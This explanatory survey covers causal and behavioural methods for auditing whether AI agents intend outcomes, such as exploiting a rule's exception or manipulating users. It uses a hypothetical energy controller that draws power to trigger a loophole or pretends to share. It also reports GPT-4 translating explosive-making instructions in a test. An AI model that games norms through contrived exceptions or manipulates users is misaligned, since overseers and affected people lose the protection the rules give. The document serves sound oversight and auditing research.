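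Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to manipulate opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the system's reward.

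The energy controller's diagram also has a chain, from the draw through the shortage and the lifted ban to the profit on stored energy. The same chain appears in genuine sharing, the loophole and the pretext, so it shows only that a controller could gain from the exception. A designer could break the chain by allowing purchases only when the controller would have been short after asking for all 10 units. This would stop the loophole and the pretext and still permit a purchase in an outside shortage, but the generous controller would lose its purchase, as it does under Lex.

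### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. They show that this fails when an agent wants two outcomes and either would be enough to make it act. In their example, Louis wants to kill both his cousin Rufus and Sibella, so he plants a bomb at the table where they are going to have lunch. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were safe. The idea therefore implies that he intended neither death.

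Their remedy is to test outcomes in groups. If both Rufus and Sibella were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant a bomb and risk prison. The two deaths together explain what he did, so he intended both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this test to variables, such as whether a patient survives an operation. The intended value must then be the best one the agent thought possible. Ward and colleagues object that this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a video app's algorithm earns reward while people watch, and earns the most when they fall asleep with the app running, though it cannot influence whether they fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then implies that the algorithm intends people to "watch" in their sleep and does not intend them to watch the videos it chose.

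Ward and colleagues therefore test particular outcomes. An agent intended an outcome of its action if, were another action guaranteed to cause the same outcome, that other action would be at least as good for the agent. In simplified notation, their condition is:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U(Y_π)]

- π is the policy the agent follows. For the loophole controller, this is to draw 8 units and buy.
- π̂ is an alternative from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed. Here it is to draw 10 units and buy whenever buying is allowed.
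- U is the agent's total utility, and E is the value it expects, given its own beliefs.
- Y is the group of outcomes under test. Y_π means that these outcomes turn out as they would have under π, although the agent now follows π̂.

The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it follows, π, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y happened anyway. When the right side is at least as large, the agent has nothing else to gain from π, so the outcomes in Y explain its choice.

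A second condition is that no smaller group of outcomes may pass the test. Ward and colleagues illustrate it with a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. She would keep her money if all four outcomes were guaranteed, but she would also keep it if only the first three were. Being on the mailing list is therefore not part of the smallest group, so she did not intend it.

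The full definition can also limit the guarantee to particular circumstances. In one example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy wanted that outcome but did not intentionally cause it.

The condition about smaller groups also explains why an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence. If the agent believes the outcome will be the same whatever policy it follows, guaranteeing that outcome adds nothing to the right side of the inequality. Any group that passes the test with the outcome therefore also passes without it, so the outcome never belongs to a smallest group. The result depends on the agent's beliefs rather than the facts, which satisfies Ashton's third requirement.

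A drawback of the definition is that it needs a value for combinations of events that may never occur. Ashton raises this objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, asking how much a bomber should value an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded. In the energy controller's case, a lifted ban with a full supply never occurs under the norm as written, but it would plainly be worth 4, the value of the stored energy.

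### The energy controller's totals

The following calculations, which are not in the paper, apply the definition to the five versions. In each case the alternative is to draw 10 units and buy if the ban allows it. "Exception guaranteed" means the ban is lifted even though the controller has a full supply. "Gift guaranteed" means the neighbour receives 2 units from somewhere else, and the controller values this as much as its own gift.

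| Version | Actual total | Draw 10, exception guaranteed | Draw 10, gift guaranteed | Draw 10, both guaranteed | Did it intend the exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole | 3 | 4 | no gift | no gift | yes |
| Pretext | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | yes |
| Genuine sharing | 9 | 4 | 6 | 10 | yes, as one of two joint reasons |
| Outside shortage | 3 | not needed | no gift | no gift | no |
| Mistake | -6 | not needed | no gift | no gift | no |

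In the loophole, the controller earned 3 by leaving itself short. If it could have bought anyway, it would have drawn 10 instead, because that would have earned it 4. It therefore intended the exception. The same is true in the pretext, where it earned 3.5, which is also less than 4.

When the sharing is genuine, neither the exception nor the gift passes the test alone. Drawing 10 would be worth only 4 if the exception alone were guaranteed and only 6 if the gift alone were, both below the 9 that the controller actually gets. If both were guaranteed, drawing 10 would be worth 10, since the controller would avoid the shortage and lose nothing else. The exception and the gift together are the smallest group that passes, so the definition counts both as intended.

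The definition clears the controller in the outside shortage case because the controller could not influence the exception. In the mistake case, the controller wrongly believes there is an exception, but it thinks the pool, not its own draw, caused the shortage.

The verdict on the generous controller, which may look like a flaw in the definition, depends on the fact that the controller would have left itself short in order to buy even if it had no neighbour. Suppose stored energy were worth only 0.5 to it. Its total would then be -1 + 6 + 0.5 = 5.5, and guaranteeing the gift alone would make drawing 10 worth 6. The gift would explain the shortage by itself, so the definition would clear the controller. In this example, then, the definition clears a controller that shares if it would not have accepted a shortage just for permission to buy.

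We can ask the same question about the person who wrote the program. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward's definition this way, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it was the reason for an algorithm's design. For the routine "draw 8, buy", we would ask what its author would have written if the controller could always buy. An author exploiting the exception would have written "draw 10, buy", while a technician protecting an old valve would still have limited the draw to 8.

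### Choices that change the verdict

The answer can depend on which variables the modeler puts in the diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a trolley that will stop before it reaches five people only if it hits a man on a side track. If the model treats hitting him and his death as separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, that person intends the death too.

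The verdict on the pretext depends on a similar choice. The calculations above treat the lifted ban as separate from the shortage and the loss of 1 it brings. If a single variable covers all of these, guaranteeing it leaves a controller that draws 10 with -1 + 4 = 3, which is less than its actual 3.5. The shortage then explains the draw only together with the gift, which brings the total to exactly 3.5. The definition therefore gives the pretext the same verdict as genuine sharing.

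The test's result also depends on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way.

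Suppose we likewise add the bare loophole to the generous controller's alternatives, so that it could also draw 8, give nothing away and buy. If its neighbour were guaranteed the energy, this would bring the controller 3 + 6 = 9, as much as it actually gets. The gift now passes the test on its own, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula the exception is no longer in the smallest group. The pretext controller still intends the exception. So whether the generous controller counts as intending the exception depends on whether we compare it with a controller that obeys or one that cheats. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing with a default action, or with what society regards as the moral choice. For a norm, the natural choice is to draw the full 10, which gives the verdict of joint reasons again.

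### But-for tests and mixed motives

Another way to test the controller is to ask whether it would still have drawn 8 units if the exception were removed, so that a shortage lifted no ban. Lawyers call this a but-for test, because it checks whether the agent would have acted but for a certain reason. The controller fails in the loophole and pretext cases, where it would have drawn 10 units, and passes in the case of genuine sharing, where it would have made its gift anyway.

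*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) proposes such a test for observed behaviour. To find out whether athletes train to win medals, one could bar them from competitions and see whether they train as often as before. Compagno warns that blocking one effect may block others that follow from it. If people get fit only by losing weight, stopping them from losing weight can't show which of the two they wanted. An investigator of the energy controller should therefore suspend the exception rather than prevent the shortage, because preventing the shortage would also remove its cost.

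For a single outcome in this example, guaranteeing the exception and removing it give the same result. Let g be the value of the gift and v the value of the stored energy. The controller compares g + v - 1 with v if the exception is guaranteed, and g - 1 with 0 if it is removed. In both cases, it still draws 8 if g is greater than 1. The tests disagree about genuine sharing only because Ward and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes.

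Defenders of the generous controller can say that its interest in buying made no difference to the norm, because it would have been short that evening and the ban would have been lifted anyway. The same argument supports Marc, who would have adopted his dog with or without a lockdown. If we consider reasons in groups, the verdict on Marc depends on whether he would have got a dog just to go out if he hadn't wanted one, and it is hard to see why that should count against him.

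However, the but-for test has trouble explaining why the generous controller acted at all. Without the exception it would still have drawn 8 for its neighbour, and without the neighbour it would still have drawn 8 in order to buy. The test therefore implies that the controller acted for neither reason, just as it implies that Louis intended neither death. It also lets any agent with a strong enough second motive deny having acted on the first.

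But both of Louis' motives are murderous, whereas one of the controller's is innocent and would have been enough on its own. A better but-for test might remove all the objectionable reasons together. Louis would then not plant the bomb, and the controller would still help its neighbour. Somebody would have to decide which reasons are objectionable, much as the designer of a Lex-O agent has to list approved objectives. Unlike Lex-O, though, this test checks whether the innocent reason was strong enough, so it still detects the pretext.

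American law has not settled on one answer either. Verstein's *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* identifies four standards, under which a bad motive counts if it was the primary motive, a but-for motive, the sole motive or any motive at all. Courts increasingly use the but-for standard, he writes in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018). Workers who claim age discrimination have to meet it, for example, as Noonan explains in *The Impact of Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc*. But for discrimination based on race or religion, the bad motive only has to be one of several, according to a summary of the Supreme Court case *Univ. of Tex. Southwestern Med. Ctr. v. Nassar*. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* recommends something close to the test for groups of outcomes, the NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions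 that was sufficient for the result.

Congress adopted a compromise for race and religion in 1991. *Supreme Court Limits Mixed Motive Standard*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that an employer breaks the law if race was a motivating factor in a decision. If the employer shows it would have made the same decision anyway, the worker can recover legal fees but can't get damages or the job back.

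A similar compromise would suit the generous controller. It should be allowed to keep its purchase, because its gift would have lifted the ban anyway. But an auditor should record that the exception was also a sufficient reason for the gift, because this controller will use the loophole on the first evening without a neighbour.

### Changing the situation and watching

So far the investigator has needed to know the controller's values and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, which requires neither. An agent behaviourally intends a group of outcomes if guaranteeing them makes it change its policy, and guaranteeing any smaller group does not. Here are the units that each controller would draw if it always chose the best policy, again worked out for the example:

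| Change to the evening | Loophole | Pretext | Genuine sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The ban is lifted for everyone | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| The neighbour gets 2 units from elsewhere | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Both of these | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A shortage no longer lifts the ban | 10 | 10 | 8 |

An investigator could find the joint reasons behind genuine sharing by trying the first two changes separately and then together. The last row is the but-for test.

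Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a best policy under every possible intervention. Guaranteeing outcomes that π already brings about does not change the value of π. If the agent switches to π̂ once those outcomes are guaranteed, π̂ must now be at least as good as π, so the inequality holds. Conversely, if the guarantee makes π̂ better, an optimal agent will switch. Ties require the further assumption that the agent chooses π over π̂ only when π is strictly better.

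Robust optimality is a demanding assumption. The mistaken controller fails it, because an agent that responded optimally to its real supply would not buy when it already had a full 10 units. The behavioural definition also applies to systems that nobody would call agents. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it behaviourally intends the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, and think the definition is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

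An investigator also has to make the changes, not just read old logs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its usual patients. They ask what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two models of the world that the AI might have learnt, both fitting everything an observer has seen. On their equations, under one model, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. Similarly, a year of ordinary evenings may not show what the energy controller would do if it could always buy.

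### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on two kinds of machine-learning system. One was an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In earlier experiments, di Langosco and others had placed the coin directly in front of such an agent, which ignored it and ran on to the end. When Ward and colleagues guaranteed that their agent would get the coin, its policy did not change, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, which leads them to conclude that it had intended to get the coin.

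The result illustrates the method well because both agents run to the right and collect the coin during ordinary play. For the negative verdict, Ward and colleagues claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Ruling it out as a joint reason would require testing it in combination with other outcomes, and they say that checking every group of outcomes is infeasible.

The other system was GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that has since been replaced by much stronger ones. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat, but it recommended the aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. Because its advice changed once help was coming, GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help, on the behavioural definition. In another test, the researchers instructed it to make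 the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, so it had not intended the user to say "apple".

In a third test, the definition gave the wrong result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed the response, so the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives.

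Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. The added sentence would then have changed its beliefs, and the verdict would be false. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have known all along, and that the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Teaching the user may then have been intentional after all. This second explanation seems a poor defence of the verdict, because if the added sentence changed GPT-4's goals, we can learn little from the new response about the goals behind the old one.

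A sentence that guarantees an outcome in a prompt can also affect the model's behaviour in other ways. Suppose an investigator tells an energy controller run by a language model, "you may buy tonight whatever you draw". The model might draw 10 because it no longer needs a shortage, or because the sentence suggests that someone is checking its draw. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the wider difficulty by comparing language models with animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants food and safety, and work out what it believes from what it does. We are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. The paper suggests that models which take real actions, such as software agents, may be easier to study because their actions can contradict what they say.

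Simpler learners may have the opposite problem of not responding to the change at all. A model-free agent learns which actions pay off without learning to predict their results. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent could still meet a legal definition of intent, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief". The subjective version of the causal test doesn't fit such an agent well, because the test requires the agent's own causal model.

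The behavioural version can wrongly clear an agent of using the loophole. Suppose a model-free controller has learnt to draw 8 and buy, and its inputs don't indicate whether the ban is in force. If investigators lift the ban, it will still draw 8, so the test will clear it. If they retrained it with the ban lifted, it would probably learn to draw 10, but that would show what the training rewards, and retraining would have replaced the policy they wanted to examine.

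## Measuring intention from a driving policy

Investigators can also measure intention from a policy without retraining it. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian at a crossing. The road was slippery, and a parked truck blocked the car's view. The investigators have the car's policy, so they can look up what the car would do in any situation. But the policy contains no written goals or plans like those of a BDI agent. The car could have been careful but unlucky, reckless, or waiting for a chance to hit somebody.

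Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated this accident to show how to tell such policies apart. They compare the car with the most dangerous and the safest drivers possible in its position. If the car made a collision nearly as likely as the most dangerous driver would have, and the safest driver would have made it much less likely, they treat this as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian.

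### Agency and the intention quotient

The simulated street is a Markov decision process with about 120,000 states. A state records where the car and the pedestrian are, how fast the car is going, how slippery the road is and whether the truck is there. At each step the car brakes, accelerates or coasts. Chance affects how much the car's speed changes and where the pedestrian goes next.

A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in such a model, finds three numbers for each state:

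- P_max: the highest probability of a collision that any policy could achieve from there
- P_min: the lowest probability that any policy could achieve
- P_car: the probability under the car's own policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use them to define two measures:

scope of agency = P_max - P_min

intention quotient = (P_car - P_min) / (P_max - P_min)

The scope of agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of hitting the pedestrian that a driving policy could produce. The intention quotient is the car's place within that range, from 0 for the safest policy to 1 for the most dangerous. Suppose that at some moment the most dangerous policy would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.9, the safest with probability 0.1 and the car's own policy with probability 0.7. The scope of agency is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

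A car that had full knowledge of the street and aimed to cause a collision would have a quotient of 1. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, gives three reasons why a real agent might have a lower quotient and still intend the outcome. Its training may have stopped too early, the agent may be balancing the outcome against other goals, or it may have learnt in a model that differs slightly from the real environment.

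The quotient also depends on which drivers the researchers use for comparison. A car that parks in the middle of an empty street is unlikely to hit anyone, and including it could lower P_min and raise the quotient of every normal driver. The researchers therefore exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

To judge a whole accident, they average the agency over the trace, the sequence of states that led to the collision. They also average the quotient, but weight each state by its agency, so that the moments when the car had most control count most. Suppose the car had an agency of 0.8 and a quotient of 0.75 at one moment, then braked when it was almost too late, with an agency of 0.1 and a quotient of 0.2. The weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.9, or about 0.69, so braking at the last second hardly improves the car's score.

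### Three drivers and one accident

In the experiment, a trace with an agency of at least 0.5 counted as evidence that the car intended the collision if its quotient was at least 0.75, and as evidence that it did not if its quotient was 0.25 or less. All other traces gave no verdict. The thesis describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in most civil cases.

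The original accident had a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of only 0.18. The car was driving almost as dangerously as it could, but the method gave no verdict because even the safest driver could have done little to prevent the collision on that road.

When the evidence is this limited, the method adds counterfactual traces. According to the thesis, these keep the characteristic events of the accident but place them in a slightly different world, where the driver may have more control. In the experiment, the traces changed where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of a car, and whether the truck was there. The model checker then recalculated the three probabilities.

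The researchers added five traces at a time. With 6 traces, including the original, the average quotient was 0.78 and the average agency was 0.33. With 21 traces, these averages rose to 0.84 and 0.50, and the method found evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian. This took about 318 seconds on an ordinary computer.

The verdict concerns how the policy drives in conditions like those of the accident. It doesn't show that the car had much control on the day, when its agency was 0.18. The verdict also depends on which traces are chosen, because agency is higher on a dry road with a clear view, and the method allows investigators to favour traces with high agency.

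Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared three drivers in the same accident. The first was the driver they had already examined. The thesis explains how each was designed:

| Driver | Design | Traces | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| 2 | ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | none |
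| 3 | drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The method reached its limit of 100 traces without deciding about the second driver. That seems right for a driver that neither seeks out pedestrians nor avoids them. But the example is more a demonstration than a test, because Cano Córdoba made both the accident and the first driver by hand to illustrate the method. He writes that a more thorough validation, which the thesis does not include, would compare the scores with people's judgments of the drivers' intentions.

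The printed definition of a collision is also too broad. It includes any state in which the car is within 5 metres of the pedestrian either along the road or across it, so a car could count as colliding with someone 40 metres ahead. The researchers presumably meant to require both.

### The energy controller's quotients

The same measures can be calculated for the energy controller by treating a shortage as the target event. These calculations are not in the paper or the thesis.

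In the loophole, genuine sharing and the pretext, the controller is certain to avoid a shortage if it draws 10 units and certain to cause one if it draws 8, so its agency is 1. It draws 8 in all three versions, so its quotient is also 1. In the outside shortage, the controller will be short whatever it does, so its agency is 0, the quotient is undefined and there is no verdict. The mistaken controller draws 10 units and has a quotient of 0.

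The method would stop here, because it looks for counterfactual traces only when the evidence is unclear, and the evidence looks as clear as possible when agency and the quotient are both 1. Suppose an auditor then adds an evening on which the building's battery is broken and stored energy is worth nothing. The loophole controller would now lose 1 by drawing 8, so it draws 10. The pretext controller would get -0.5 by sharing, so it also draws 10. The generous controller still gains 5 by sharing, so it draws 8.

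| Version | Quotient on an ordinary evening | Quotient when stored energy is worth nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pretext | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Genuine sharing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside shortage | undefined | undefined | none |
| Mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is misleading because the generous controller scores higher for intending a shortage than the two controllers that wanted one so they could buy. If the auditor added two more evenings with a broken battery, the loophole controller's average would fall to 0.25, which under the experiment's thresholds is evidence that it did not intend to be short.

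The auditor would learn more by comparing the two evenings than by averaging them. As in the but-for test, the loophole and pretext controllers change their draw between evenings, and the generous controller doesn't.

The average fails because the quotient measures how strongly a policy steers towards an event, not why. When Ana adopted a dog, she made hair on her sofa about as likely as she could. Her quotient for hair would be close to 1, although the hair was only a side effect. The causal definition of intention avoids this problem by using what the agent values, which the quotient leaves out.

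The thesis suggests that recklessness and negligence produce quotients in the middle of the range. That fits the driver that ignored pedestrians, but the pattern doesn't always hold. The generous controller knowingly causes its shortage, though not on purpose, and still has the highest possible quotient.

The quotient improves on Alcaraz's responsibility test, which ignores how much difference a choice makes. Suppose again that the pool runs low on 2% of evenings and 1% of mornings, and that the controller draws in the evening. It could also have made a shortage certain by drawing 8, so its quotient is (0.02 - 0.01) / (1 - 0.01), or about 0.01. This low value correctly suggests that the controller was not trying to cause a shortage.

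### What investigators need, and what the thesis adds

To use the method, investigators need a correct model of everything relevant to the accident, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues admit that they often won't have one. They also need to express the agent as a policy for that model. If the agent is a neural network, they first have to work out what it does in the relevant states. Exact calculations take a lot of computation in large models, although investigators could estimate the probabilities from samples, which takes less computation but is less precise.

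The model also treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment, so the two controllers that drain a shared pool for each other's benefit would each have an agency of 0 over their own shortage. The researchers leave shared intentions for future work.

A more basic limit is that a policy doesn't reveal what the agent believes. In an example from the thesis, a car's faulty vision system reads 30 on speed signs as 80. The car accelerates to 80 in every 30 zone, and its quotient suggests that it is speeding on purpose, although it is trying to drive at the speed limit. Cano Córdoba defends the measure by arguing that, for other road users, this car behaves exactly like one that speeds deliberately.

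This is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it doesn't help identify norm avoidance. If the target event is a forbidden purchase rather than a shortage, the energy controller with the faulty meter has a quotient of 1. But the controller believed the purchase was allowed, so under Ashton's requirement that the agent's own view counts, it did not intend to break the ban.

The thesis also defines commitment, drawing loosely on Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. So a driver that gave up once the pedestrian was out of reach could still have been committed to hitting her. This definition could distinguish a driver that pursued a pedestrian from one that briefly swerved towards her. It wouldn't distinguish the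 loophole from genuine sharing, because both controllers have a quotient of 1 when they choose how much to draw.

Another addition is a proof that an agent's quotient for avoiding an event equals 1 minus its quotient for reaching it. The cautious driver has a quotient of 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian, and therefore 0.86 for avoiding her. Investigators can use the same calculation to ask whether an agent tried to prevent harm.

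### Questioning the program with a logic solver

If investigators have the agent's code, they can find out what it would do in other situations without a model of the street. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for this called soid. An investigator specifies a situation, such as where another car was and what it was signalling, and an action, such as entering an intersection. The tool then follows every path the code could take in that situation (symbolic execution) and writes the paths as a logical formula.

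A solver, a program that works out whether such formulas can be true, handles three kinds of question:

- Did the agent take this action in the situation recorded in its log?
- Might it have taken the action in at least one of a range of other situations?
- Would it have taken the action in all of them?

For a "would" question, the solver checks that this formula holds for all possible values:

(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β

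Here φ describes the range of situations, F the situation that actually occurred, Π the code's paths and β the action. The term ¬F excludes the actual situation, so only alternatives affect the answer. For a "might" question, the solver looks for a case in which φ, ¬F, Π and β are all true. When it finds one, or finds an exception to a "would" claim, it gives the investigator the details. The answers are proofs about the code, whereas trials of a running system cover only the situations that someone tried.

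Judson and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way entered an intersection because another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the first car by reinforcement learning, with the same surrounding code. The standard version lost a lot of reward for crashing and gained some for speed. The impatient version gained reward only for speed, and the pathological version gained most of its reward from crashes. All three entered the intersection, so what they did that day could not distinguish them. Two further questions could:

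| Car | Would it have entered whatever the other car signalled? | Would it have entered wherever the other car was, within a set range? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no |
| Impatient | yes | yes |
| Pathological | yes | no |

The signal question took just under 8 seconds for each car. The position question took about three to four minutes, because the solver had to handle a continuous range of values and the code had 19 paths instead of 3. Adding a third car that played no part in the crash created no extra paths but roughly doubled the time for the signal question.

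Each car has its own pattern of answers, but the pattern alone doesn't reveal a motive. The pathological car's "no" means only that it would have stayed where it was for at least one position of the other car. Judson and colleagues had proposed asking more directly whether the car would have waited, perhaps to bait the other car into crossing its path, if it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signalling a turn. Their published timings don't include that question. The researchers leave the final judgement to the investigator, who must find the explanation that best fits the answers, as a court does with a human defendant.

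Because the tool examines the whole program, it can account for faults outside the part that makes the decision. In another test, a program used a decision tree to classify people's health risks. The program expected metric measurements but received pounds and inches, so it calculated body mass indexes that were far too low. The tree was correct, so studying it alone would not have exposed the fault. When the researchers asked whether any weight would have led the program to classify a certain person as high risk, the tool found such a weight in about 4 seconds.

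An auditor could separate genuine sharing from the pretext by asking the solver whether the controller might have drawn all 10 units if stored energy had been worth some other amount. This again is worked out for the example, and it assumes that the controller's code reads the value of stored energy as an input. The solver would find such an amount for the pretext controller, since sharing is not worthwhile for it when stored energy is worth less than 0.5. It would also find one for the loophole controller, at any value below 1. For the generous controller, it would prove that no such amount exists, because a gift worth 6 outweighs the shortage even if stored energy is worth nothing. An auditor who tested only a few evenings could miss the values at which the pretext controller stops sharing.

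The tool assumes that the program is deterministic, and the 2023 version does not support deep neural networks. Investigators also have to make sure that the logs are accurate and that the code is what was running in the car, since a manufacturer could supply a different program.

Even a correct proof can fail to expose a contrived exception. If the controller's code consists of the single routine "draw 8, buy", the solver will prove that the controller draws 8 units at every value of stored energy, which is the same result it gives for the generous controller.

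## Inferring goals from what an agent was seen to do

Sometimes an auditor has only a log of what the controller did, without its code or policy. Working out an agent's goal from such a log is called goal recognition. Plan recognition also reconstructs the rest of the agent's plan. A well-known symbolic method for both takes a planner, a program that searches for an optimal sequence of actions to achieve a given goal, and uses it to infer the goal from the observed actions.

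### Planning in reverse

Earlier recognisers mostly compared an agent's actions with a library of handwritten plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a description of what each action requires and what it changes. This helps with contrived exceptions because, if the description includes the ban and its exception, the planner can find "draw 8, buy" without anyone listing the loophole in advance.

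Their first method keeps a candidate goal only if at least one of the optimal plans for it fits the observed actions. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees it take the T off the A, take the R off the E, and pick up the T. Each word takes at least 14 moves, but only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes those three moves in that order. The method therefore keeps "tray" and drops the other two.

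This assumes that agents are perfectly efficient. If someone walks to a shop by a slightly roundabout route, the method can rule out every destination, including the shop. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave each goal a probability instead. For each goal G and log O, the planner finds two costs:

- c(G, O): the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the logged actions in order
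- c(G, not O): the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't

The difference between them determines the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the log if the agent has that goal:

Δ = c(G, O) - c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

If the logged actions are the efficient way to achieve G, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half. The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. Bayes' rule then multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior probability, which is how probable the goal was before anyone saw the log, and scales the results to add up to 1.

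An example from Ramírez and Geffner shows why the logged actions are compared with the alternatives to them, and not simply with the optimal plan overall. An agent can move sideways or straight up, and its first step is up. Three possible destinations lie above it, one directly overhead and one off to each side. The step is on a shortest path to all three, but an agent going to the one overhead had to start by moving up, while an agent going to either of the others could have started by moving sideways. The step is therefore better evidence for the destination overhead.

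### The energy controller's log

The following calculations apply the method to the energy controller and do not come from the papers. The log has one entry, "drew 8", and the pool had 10 units available. The candidate goals are storing energy, supplying the neighbour and running the building, which is the controller's own need. The goals have equal priors, and β is 1. A plan gets a penalty of 1 if it leaves the controller short and 10 if it includes a forbidden purchase.

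| Goal | Cheapest plan with the draw of 8 | Cheapest plan without it | Likelihood | Probability after the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing energy | 1 | 10 | about 1 | 0.44 |
| Supplying the neighbour | 1 | impossible | 1 | 0.44 |
| Running the building | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

A controller that wants to store energy could draw 10 and buy anyway, but that would cost it 10. The controller can't supply the neighbour without leaving 2 units in the pool. A controller that only wants to run the building has no reason to draw 8, so running the building becomes the least likely goal. The 2009 method would have dropped that goal and kept the other two.

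To tell whether the goal was to store energy or to supply the neighbour, the auditor needs to know whether the neighbour received the 2 units. If the log would record any delivery but shows none, the auditor can follow Ramírez and Geffner and remove the missing action from the planner's description. This makes supplying the neighbour impossible and raises the probability of storing energy to 0.79. If the log does record a delivery, supplying the neighbour becomes the most likely goal, because a controller whose only goal was to store energy could just as easily have left the units in the pool.

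| Log | Storing energy | Supplying the neighbour | Running the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Drew 8, neighbour received nothing | 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Drew 8, neighbour received 2 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Drew 8, neighbour received 2, bought energy | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The delivery reveals the bare loophole but not the pretext. In the last row, the two goals are tied again after the purchase, and genuine sharing and the pretext both produce exactly this log.

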